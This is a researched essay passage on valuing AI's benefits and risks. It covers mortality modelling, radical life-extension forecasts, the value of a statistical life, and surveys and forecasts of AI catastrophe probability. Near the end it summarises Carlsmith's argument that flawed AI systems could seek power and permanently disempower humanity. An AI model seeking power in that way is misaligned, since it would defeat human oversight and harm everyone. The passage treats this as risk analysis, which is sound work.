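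Neither study shows how many lives the cars save. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's entire distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The cars also operate only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The total effect is still small. When its fleet was driving 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or some 45 a year. A rule aimed at the most capable general-purpose models would probably leave these cars on the road, so their benefits belong in the baseline.

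### Turning death rates into years of life

Demographers convert death rates into life expectancy with a life table. They take the death rate at each age in a given year and apply those rates, age by age, to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns, recording how many are alive at each birthday. They add up all the years the group lives and divide by 100,000. The result depends heavily on how death rates change with age.

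The simplest assumption is that death rates don't change with age. If a fixed share m of people dies each year, the share still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and the average length of life is 1/m. Similarly, the chance of rolling a six with a die is one in six, so the average wait for a six is six rolls. In Jones's 2023 model, a death rate of 1 percent gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones supposes that AI halves the rate to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

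Jones calls this a large change. The constant death rate keeps the equations simple, but it also implies that a 90-year-old is no more likely to die this year than a 20-year-old and can expect to live another century.

Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this kind of exponential growth in 1825. The death rate at age x is roughly a × 2^(x/8), where a sets the overall level. Halving the death rate at every age gives a × 2^(x/8) / 2, which equals a × 2^((x−8)/8), so a 68-year-old now has the risk that a 60-year-old had before. People reach each level of risk eight years later, and life expectancy therefore rises by about eight years.

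The calculations in the table compare the two assumptions and are not forecasts. The middle column applies the eight-year doubling from birth and starts from a life expectancy of 80, while the right-hand column starts from Jones's 100.

| Cut in death rates at every age | Life expectancy if rates double every 8 years of age | Life expectancy if rates are constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 |
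| 10% | 81 | 111 |
| 25% | 83 | 133 |
| 50% | 88 | 200 |
| 75% | 96 | 400 |
| 90% | 107 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 160 | 100,000 |

Doubling life expectancy requires a 50 percent cut in mortality rates if they are constant with age, but a 99.9 percent cut if they rise with age. This difference is important for judging AI because the catastrophic risk that is acceptable in Jones's model increases sharply when AI halves mortality.

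Slowing the rise in death rates with age would lengthen lives far more than lowering the rates by the same proportion at every age. If death rates doubled every 16 years from age 20 onward, instead of every eight, people who reached 20 would live to about 125 on average, even with no change in their risk of dying at 20. A treatment that did this would have to act on aging itself.

A 10 percent cut in mortality would save 340,000 Americans in its first year, but counting that many lives saved every year forever would greatly exaggerate the benefit. Because of the rising pattern, the people saved would die, on average, not many years later. If the number of births stays the same, the yearly number of deaths climbs back to its old level as the population ages, and the lasting gain is about 1.2 years of life per person.

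### Why curing one disease adds only a few years

A person who survives cancer at 75 still has a 75-year-old's heart, arteries and brain. The risks from all of these keep doubling with age, so the person soon dies of something else. Demographers call this the problem of competing causes.

The gain in life expectancy from eliminating a cause of death is the share of people who would have died of it, multiplied by the average number of extra years they would live. Cancer accounts for about a fifth of American deaths. If that share were the same at every age, a complete cure would add about 2.6 years to life expectancy, given that death rates double every eight years. The people saved would live 13 more years on average, and the other four-fifths would gain nothing. Curing heart disease, which causes a similar share of deaths, would add about as much on its own. Curing both would add 5.9 years,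 slightly more than the sum, because if only one disease were cured, some of the people saved from it would die of the other.

These figures are approximate. Cancer kills more people in middle age than the calculation assumes, so a real cure would probably add a little more to life expectancy. The calculation also ignores illness. People are better off if they avoid years of chemotherapy or disability, even if they live no longer.

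Preventing a death adds more to life expectancy when the person is young. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or just over 1 percent of deaths at Jones's baseline rate. If each victim would otherwise have lived 40 more years, ending road deaths would add almost half a year to life expectancy. That is nearly a fifth of the gain from curing cancer, even though cancer kills many times more people.

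Drugs for rarer diseases have a much smaller effect on average life expectancy. Suppose one person in a hundred would die of pulmonary fibrosis, and a drug gave each of them three extra years. National life expectancy would rise by 0.03 years, or 11 days. AI would need to find hundreds of drugs with a similar effect to add ten years.

### Where 1,400 years comes from

Bostrom uses the constant-rate formula to estimate lifespan after superintelligence. In developed countries, about 0.05 to 0.08 percent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 percent a year for life, the average remaining lifespan would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Bostrom compares this with 40 years under present conditions, roughly the gap between global life expectancy of 73 and the median age of a little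 over 30.

Here the formula fits the assumption, because Bostrom supposes that medicine has abolished the effects of aging. But the assumption is a strong one. The treatments would have to restore people who are already old, since Bostrom applies the figure to everyone now alive. They would also have to keep working for many centuries, and no new danger could replace the old ones.

Even a small remaining danger would shorten such long lives considerably. If people also faced a 0.1 percent chance each year of dying in a war or other disaster, the average would fall from 1,400 years to about 590. The same extra danger would take only a few years off a normal lifespan. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. Both arguments are sound, and they show that the estimate depends almost entirely on how safe an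 unfamiliar future world would be, so it provides little information about medicine.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain of 20 years, in case aging somehow remains untreated. Even that would be an extraordinary achievement, because under the eight-year pattern, death rates at every age would have to fall by more than four-fifths to give people with about 40 years left another 20.

### The dispute over radical life extension

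Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150. He pointed out that life expectancy had already almost doubled during the twentieth century.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the earlier gain came from keeping children alive. Saving a newborn adds about 80 years of life, while saving an 80-year-old adds roughly ten. Few children now die in rich countries, so those countries cannot repeat that gain. Raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 by cutting death rates by the same proportion at every age would require a cut of more than 99.8 percent. The claim therefore depends on AI finding a way to slow or reverse aging.

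Demographers who extrapolate from past data expect much less. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) forecast how long people born in 23 rich countries between 1939 and 2000 will live on average. This measure, cohort life expectancy, differs from the more familiar period life expectancy, which combines the death rates of a single year and does not allow for later progress.

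In the leading countries, women's average lifespan rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. On that trend, women born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average. Andrade and colleagues used six forecasting methods, and all six gave a smaller gain for later generations, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year. None of the generations they studied is forecast to reach an average of 100.

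Forecasters have been too pessimistic about longevity before, so Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938. Several methods underestimated how long those people would live, but by too little to explain the whole slowdown. The researchers also recalculated the Swiss results with death rates falling twice as fast as forecast. The gain per birth year rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well short of the 0.52 years for people born in Switzerland between 1900 and 1938. More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which are already known for everyone in the study.

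The demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues went further in a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, concluding from data on ten long-lived populations that the era of rapid gains in life expectancy was over and that deaths were bunching between ages 65 and 95, as *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* explains. At recent death rates, only 5.1 percent of women and 1.8 percent of men would reach 100, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* Olshansky and colleagues wrote that radical life extension this century was implausible unless medicine could slow biological aging.

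Other demographers take continued gains in the leading regions as evidence that life expectancy can still rise. In Bonnet and colleagues' study, it kept rising there through the 2010s, by 77 days a year for men and 44 for women. Their case is stronger for men, since women's yearly gains there were about a quarter smaller than in the 1990s. There is also evidence that the oldest ages at death can rise. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* found that the age at which death rates become extremely high barely changed among Swedish men born over the two centuries before 1900. Among people born after 1900, death at old ages began to shift later, which may raise the record lifespan.

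But this dispute covers a fairly narrow range, and neither side's data point to lifespans of 150. Adding 20 years to life expectancy at the leading regions' pace in the 2010s would take about 95 years for men and 166 for women. The optimistic and pessimistic demographers also have much in common, and Carlo Giovanni Camarda co-wrote both the 2025 forecasts and the regional study.

The data also cannot rule out much longer lives. Past death rates show only what current medicine can achieve, according to *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now*, an interview from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The interview notes that organisms from yeast to primates can slow their own aging when food is scarce, so aging can be changed in at least some species. Pifarré i Arolas told the Miami Herald that the 2025 forecasts likewise assume no major breakthrough. According to Scientific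 American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky favors more research on aging to add healthy years, but does not promise much longer lives.

The disagreement with Amodei and Bostrom is therefore about whether AI can produce a treatment for aging, and how soon anyone could show that it works. Testing one would be harder than testing rentosertib. About 4 in 1,000 people aged 50 die each year. If 3,000 of them joined a trial and half took a drug that cut their death rate by 50%, researchers would see about three deaths a year in the treated group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need many more people, many more years, or a reliable way to measure aging without waiting for people to die.

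Insilico is interested in that third option. Proffitt reports that the company looks for proteins linked to "aging clocks", which estimate from chemical markers how far a body has aged. According to Proffitt, Zhavoronkov hopes to treat aging itself one day through the protein that rentosertib blocks. Insilico says its laboratory results do not establish the drug as an anti-aging therapy. Before an aging clock could shorten trials, researchers would have to show that people whose clocks slow down live longer, which also takes time. For this reason alone, a doubling of lifespan within ten years looks very unlikely, even if AI finds the right drug early.

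Supporters of radical life extension reply that a modest early success could lead to much larger ones. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) argued that people who gained a decade from an early treatment might live to receive a better one, and that medicine could eventually improve faster than they aged. Under the eight-year pattern, a person's risk of dying rises by about 9 percent with each birthday, so death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8 percent a year to keep that risk constant. That is equivalent to adding a full year to life expectancy every year. Men in Western Europe's leading regions gained about a fifth of a year per year in the 2010s.

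The most extreme of these possibilities accounts for most of the average gain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI raises people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and a 90 percent chance that it adds eight years. The expected gain is about 143 years, and 136 of them come from the unlikely case. If the chance of that case is 1 percent instead, the expected gain falls to about 22 years. That probability can't be estimated from trials or life tables, so an assessment should state the figure it assumes and report the ordinary medical gains separately.

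## Converting income and years of life into one unit

Growth forecasts come as percentages of GDP, medical gains as years of life, and catastrophes as probabilities of death. To add these up, economists convert all three into utility, a number for how good a year of someone's life is. They infer these numbers from people's choices, mainly from how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs.

### The value of extra income

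In Jones's models, the utility of a year depends on consumption, c, the goods and services a person uses in that year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ equals 1, this becomes u(c) = ū + log c, where log is the natural logarithm. The exponent γ is the curvature of utility, or how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2.

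Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero. The choice of zero is arbitrary, but it means that a life worth living must have utility above zero. When γ is above 1, the second term of the formula is negative, so without the constant ū every life would count as worse than death, however rich the person. Economists choose ū so that the formula matches what people will pay to stay alive.

As consumption grows, the negative term shrinks toward zero, so utility can approach ū but never exceed it. In the table, average US consumption today equals 1, and ū is set so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's calibration.

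| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 | Utility if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, a year with infinite consumption is only 17 percent better than a year at today's average, and people get half of that gain the first time their consumption doubles. If γ is 3, more consumption can add at most 8 percent. Two analysts with the same growth forecasts but different values of γ can therefore disagree about whether explosive growth would be a huge benefit or a modest one.

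The ceiling limits the value of each year of life but not the number of years, which is why longer lives matter so much in Jones's models. The formula also assumes that future wealth buys more of the kinds of things people buy now. If wealth bought better health or wholly new experiences, the formula could understate its value.

### Evidence on curvature

Economists can estimate γ from how people spread their spending over time. Someone with a high γ strongly prefers steady consumption, so they hardly shift spending from now to later when interest rates rise. The willingness to make that shift is called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and in Jones's formula it equals 1/γ.

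The estimates reviewed in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) vary widely. Most studies of national consumption put the elasticity close to zero, which implies a very high γ. Questionnaires gave an upper limit of 0.36, or a γ of at least 2.8. But a survey of research on individual households put the elasticity slightly above 1, which implies a γ just below 1, where utility has no ceiling. Murphy and Topel chose 0.8, which corresponds to a γ of 1.25.

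Jones favors values of γ above 1, partly because at 1 or below, a chance of infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds "unappealing". Many people would agree, but disliking the formula's conclusion tells us little about how people actually value money. Jones has used γ = 1 as the main case in other work, so an assessment should report results for at least γ = 1 and γ = 2.

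### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL), such as the common American figure of $10 million, is estimated mostly from wages. In Murphy and Topel's example, workers want an extra $500 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, which makes the VSL $5 million. Researchers estimate this extra pay by comparing wages across industries and occupations with different death rates, after adjusting for other differences between the workers. They can also estimate the VSL from the prices of products that make fatal accidents less likely.

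Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call the wage premium the "most enduring measure" of how people trade money for safety. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) doubts that the premium exists, citing the economist Peter Dorman to argue that there is no evidence that workers demand higher pay before they take dangerous jobs. Another objection is that employers with little competition can hold wages down, so the premium does not reflect what workers would want. The Cato Institute's *VSL Labor Market Competition* reports that this creates no large bias. The method still requires workers to know roughly how dangerous their jobs are and to have other jobs they could take.

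US agencies now value a statistical life at somewhat more than Jones's $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting any dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, citing "false precision" in its earlier practice.

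To compare a cure with a catastrophe, an analyst also needs the value of a statistical life year (VSLY). Jones divides $10 million by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives a VSLY of $250,000. Dividing $14.2 million by 40 gives $355,000.

Newer estimates are much higher. The economist W. Kip Viscusi puts the VSLY at $600,000 to $800,000 with a 3 percent discount rate (Solum, *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, 2026). Viscusi based this range on death rates by industry and occupation, and found somewhat lower values after adjusting those rates for age. The estimate is substantially lower without discounting and more than doubles at a 10 percent rate.

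Discounting explains much of the gap between Viscusi and Jones. At 3 percent, 40 future years count as about 23 years today, so a life valued at $10 million works out to $433,000 a year. Using $14.2 million raises that to $614,000, which is within Viscusi's range. An analyst who uses the higher annual figure must also discount later years at 3 percent, because multiplying $700,000 by every year of a long life without discounting would greatly exaggerate its value.

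### A year of life in years of consumption

The VSLY and the utility formula meet in a ratio that Jones calls v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. A year of life provides utility u(c). An extra dollar of consumption provides u′(c), the slope of the utility curve. A year is therefore worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars, and dividing by annual consumption gives

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

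With a VSLY of $250,000 and consumption of $40,000, the ratio is 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6. For the utility formula above, v(c) equals ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is above 1. If v(c) is 6, consumption is 1 and γ is 2, then ū − 1 = 6, so ū is 7.

Both inputs have since risen. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, uses 2023 consumption of $56,000 a person and keeps the VSL at $10 million, which implies a ratio of about 4.5. Using the Department of Transportation's VSL instead brings the ratio back to 6.3, and using Viscusi's range gives 11 to 14.

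| Value of a year of life | Annual consumption | v(c) | Most that infinite consumption can add to a year's value (γ = 2) | What doubling consumption adds (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $40,000 | 6 | 17% | 12% |
| $355,000 | $56,000 | 6.3 | 16% | 11% |
| $600,000 | $56,000 | 10.7 | 9% | 6% |
| $800,000 | $56,000 | 14.3 | 7% | 5% |

A higher value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) makes growth less valuable relative to staying alive, so growth alone could justify only a smaller risk of catastrophe. It does not change the comparison between longer lives and the risk of death, because both are already measured in years of life.

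The ratio also rises as people get richer. If consumption doubles, v(c) goes from 6 to 6.7 when γ is 1, and from 6 to 13 when γ is 2. We can therefore also check γ against evidence on how the value of life changes with income. In Jones's formula, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v(c) percent, which is about 2.2 percent when γ is 2. But the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* concluded from a review of research that a 1 percent rise in income raises VSL by 1 percent. Taken literally, that implies a γ of about 0.8 and no ceiling on utility.

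Using evidence on saving, Murphy and Topel expect the value of a year to rise by more than 1.33 percent. Neither figure fits well with a γ of 2. But both describe incomes close to today's, while the formula's result for explosive growth depends on what happens when people are ten or fifty times as rich.

### Estimates of what longer lives are worth

Murphy and Topel used this approach to value the roughly 30-year rise in American life expectancy over the twentieth century. They found it was worth over $1.2 million to the average American alive in 2000. As a check, they imagined offering a 30-year-old man $1 million to accept the life expectancy of 1900, which was 11.3 years shorter at his age. They estimated that he would find the choice difficult and would turn down a smaller sum.

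The gains from 1970 to 2000 were worth $95 trillion, or about $3.2 trillion a year, and progress against heart disease accounted for half of that. A permanent 1 percent cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. A $100 billion research program would therefore break even if it had a one-in-five chance of achieving the 1 percent cut.

A person saved from one disease can still die of another, so progress against one disease raises the value of progress against others. Murphy and Topel calculate that the fall in death rates since 1970 made further medical progress about 18 percent more valuable. This favors treatments that act on many diseases at once.

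*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) applied a similar model to aging itself. It estimated that slowing aging enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. About a fifth of each total goes to people not yet born. An earlier study had valued a 2.2-year gain at only $7.1 trillion. Scott and colleagues explain that the earlier study covered only people over 51, used a different VSL and discount rate, and assumed that the improvement arrived gradually.

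Their estimates for individuals are more informative than the totals. The table shows what a 40-year-old would pay for successive extra years of life expectancy.

| Extra year | If health keeps declining at the usual pace | If aging itself slows |
|---|---|---|
| First | $199,000 | $334,000 |
| Tenth | $149,000 | $286,000 |
| Twentieth | $106,000 | $236,000 |
| Thirtieth | $74,000 | $190,000 |

A year is worth far more when the person is healthy enough to enjoy it, and each additional year is worth less than the one before. This pattern in the table deserves more trust than the national totals, because it is hard to see how the table's figures produce them. An average of about $300,000 for each of 325 million Americans would come to nearly $100 trillion for the first additional year, but Scott and colleagues report $30 trillion for people now alive.

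### Growth against longevity

A consumption equivalent expresses any improvement as the rise in consumption that would be equally good. Jones and Klenow (2016) used it in *Beyond GDP?* to compare countries. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in a given country, and ask what share of American consumption would make life in the United States equally attractive.

France's consumption per person was 60 percent of the American level, but the French lived almost three years longer, worked about 340 fewer hours a year per person and had less inequality. Counting all of this, Jones and Klenow put French living standards at 92 percent of American ones. They also found that living standards grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2.1 percent. Longer lives accounted for most of the difference.

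The same method can compare AI's two main benefits. Suppose AI halves death rates at every age, which raises life expectancy from 80 to 88 years if death rates double every eight years of age. Ignoring discounting and future growth, a life of 88 years at today's consumption has a total utility of 88 × 6 = 528. An 80-year life would match it if each year had a utility of 6.6. How much richer people would have to be depends on γ:

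- If γ is 1, then 6 + log c = 6.6, so consumption would have to rise by 82 percent.
- If γ is 2, then 7 − 1/c = 6.6, so consumption would have to be 2.5 times as high.
- If γ is 3, utility cannot exceed 6.5, so no amount of consumption would be enough.

Growth compares more favorably with smaller medical gains. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI. If everyone's consumption permanently rose by that much, the gain would be worth about 3.7 years of life when γ is 1, or 3.2 years when γ is 2. The 8 percent gain in the substantial scenario would be worth about one year. A cure for cancer, which would add roughly 2.6 years, falls between them. These comparisons overstate the value of growth, because labor income hardly rises in either scenario and many people might not consume much more.

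When γ is 1, one extra year of life in 80 is worth as much as a rise in consumption of nearly 8 percent. Consumption makes up about two-thirds of GDP, so this is about 5 percent of GDP. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, uses a more detailed model and similarly finds that an extra year is worth 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually in a range of countries.

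Discounting lowers the value of longer life because the added years come last. With a 3 percent annual discount rate applied from birth, eight more years after age 80 add only about 2 percent to the discounted length of life, compared with 10 percent without discounting. The equivalent increase in consumption falls from 82 percent to 14 percent, or to about 27 percent if the analyst also recalculates the value of a year of life at the same rate.

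### From small risks to large ones

Wage studies measure risks of around 1 in 10,000, while the risks people discuss for AI are often a hundred or a thousand times as large. The usual method is to multiply the risk by the value of a statistical life (VSL). Jones (2025) multiplies a 1 percent risk by a VSL of $10 million and gets $100,000 a person, which is more than annual GDP per person of $85,000. People could pay that over ten or twenty years, but at a 20 percent risk the same calculation gives $2 million, which is more than most people have.

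The utility formula shows where multiplication fails. Each figure in the table is a share of consumption in every remaining year of life, calculated on the assumption that γ is 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and consumption does not otherwise grow.

| One-off risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most a person would give up to avoid it | Least a person would need to accept it |
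|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | No amount is enough |

For small risks, the three numbers are almost identical. For large ones, multiplication overstates what people would pay to remove a danger and understates the compensation they would want for accepting it. The last column applies when deciding whether to allow the launch of a risky system, because the launch would create a new danger. If the danger already exists, the third column is the right one for decisions about safety spending.

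If γ were 1, consumption 4.5 times as high would compensate for the 20 percent risk. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, both versions of the formula give the same required increase in consumption, 0.06 percent. Wage data on such small risks therefore can't be used to choose between the versions for AI, and the choice has to rest on the disputed evidence on curvature.

### Whose lives and which years

A worldwide total depends heavily on whose VSL the analyst uses. At the American VSL of $14.2 million, a 1 percent chance of extinction for 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of about $1,160 trillion. If VSL is instead proportional to income, and average world income is about a sixth of the American level, the loss is about $190 trillion. Direct evidence from poor countries is scarce. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) propose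 interim values for use until the World Health Organization updates its methods, but acknowledge that they had to extrapolate. They also want analysts to report separately who gains and who loses.

Lower values for poor countries reflect how little people there can afford to pay and don't mean that their lives matter less. Measuring in utility should help, because an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, but Jones's formula can fail badly when consumption is low. With γ at 2 and ū at 7, utility is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. The formula would count the lives of the billions of people who live on less than that as worse than death.

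Jones and Klenow avoid this in their main results by using γ = 1, but a milder version of the problem remains. Life expectancy was about 50 years in Malawi and 61 in South Africa, yet their method subtracts less for early death in Malawi because it values each lost year less in a poorer country. They consider this result extreme and show that valuing the lost years at American utility widens the gap between rich and poor countries. Murphy and Topel raise the underlying question of how far consumption would have to fall before people would rather be dead, but they know of no formal evidence on it.

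Age matters even within one country. Suppose a treatment saves an 80-year-old who then lives ten more years. The benefit is $14.2 million at the Department of Transportation's VSL, but about $3.6 million at $355,000 per year of life. Extinction would kill people of every age, with an average of roughly 40 years left, so the two methods give similar answers for it. Using VSLY instead of VSL therefore favors caution, because it makes ordinary medical progress look less valuable relative to the risk of extinction.

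Attempts to vary VSL by age have been unpopular. The EPA caused an outcry in 2003 when it assigned a lower value to people over 65. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for children, to about $26 million, for use in sensitivity tests. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing thin evidence and an arbitrary drop at age 18 (Federal Register, 2026). Kniesner and Viscusi also object in *A Tale of the Tails* that a premium for children would conflict with data on how VSL changes over people's lives.

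Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) weight each year of life by health, from 1 for perfect health down to 0 for a state no better than death. They capture benefits that life expectancy misses, such as relief from pain. But ten more years with a disability weighted at 0.7 count as only seven, so saving a disabled person's life appears less valuable than saving a healthy person's. Murphy and Topel cite advice to the EPA that no published study had found disabled or chronically ill people less willing to pay for a longer life. In their model, a lifelong disability does not reduce the value of survival, though the person would still pay to remove it.

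The hardest case is the 1,400-year lifespan that Bostrom considers possible after superintelligence. Multiplying the 1,360 extra years by $250,000 gives $340 million a person. But in Scott and colleagues' estimates for slower aging, each extra year is worth about 2 percent less than the one before. If that decline continued forever, an unlimited number of extra years would be worth about $17 million to a 40-year-old today, little more than twice the value of the first thirty.

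Most of the decline comes from discounting, and a healthy person aged 500 might not see that year as nearly worthless. Scott and colleagues also find that slowing aging by a further 1 percent becomes more valuable each time, because it adds more years when life is already long. But their model stays close to present lifespans, and nobody has made a choice that would reveal how much people value the years between ages 1,200 and 1,300.

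## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

The value of avoiding a catastrophe depends on how likely it is. If each life is valued at $10 million, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to the United States, more than the country produces in a year. Jones, in the paper on safety spending, considers a 1 percent risk over the next two decades a reasonable benchmark. Some people who have worked at leading AI companies put the risk at 10, 50 or even 70 percent.

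An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so every published probability of one is a judgment. How much weight an estimate deserves depends on who gave it and what question they answered.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Most respondents answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

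| Cause named in the question | Horizon | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, since people could also destroy humanity by deliberately misusing an AI they control. Its probability therefore can't be higher, yet the median answer was twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

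The medians also don't show how widely the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of answers to the first question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. An analyst would use the median of 5 percent to represent the typical researcher's view, or the mean of 16 percent to give every researcher's view equal weight. Using the mean triples the expected deaths.

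Only 15 percent of the invited researchers took part. Those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so the results are too high if worried researchers were also more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because many questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey that date moved to 2047. Having 13 fewer years to prepare should have made the danger look greater, but the median risk estimates didn't change.

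Open questions produce different results. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" The survey team concluded that existential threats were not the researchers' main concern. This is compatible with the probability estimates, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still put the probability of extinction at 5 percent.

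Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. About 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents had preferred slower progress. But an assessment can't use support for slowing down as an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

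### Forecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of subject experts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Hadshar explains that the 169 participants made forecasts and debated them in four stages. The experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at roughly a tenth of that.

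It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether they can forecast as well over eighty years. The experts know the subject better, but people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. The table shows the median expert's answers, under two scenarios, to a question about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass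 the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These scenario estimates help an analyst avoid pairing high growth with low risk. An assessment that assumes Anthropic's extreme growth scenario should use figures close to those in the right-hand column, and one that assumes modest growth should use the left. The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if progress is rapid, so the baseline should include considerable risk.

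More forecasters would not necessarily make the answers more reliable. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes only about half of the variation in forecasts across all of LEAP's questions to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Another method divides the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) used six steps, looking ahead to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

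1. People become able to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals (65 percent).
2. They have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that reliably do what people want are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look worth using (40 percent).
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power in very harmful ways (65 percent).
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
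6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. It is one person's estimate, and small changes to the probabilities change the result a lot. Raising every probability by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100 percent, would give 13 percent, and lowering every one by ten points would give less than 2 percent.

The method can also consistently underestimate the risk. If two events each have a 50 percent chance but always happen together, the chance of both is 50 percent, whereas treating them as independent gives 25 percent. A long list of steps gives many opportunities for this mistake. The argument also covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out others, such as deliberate misuse.

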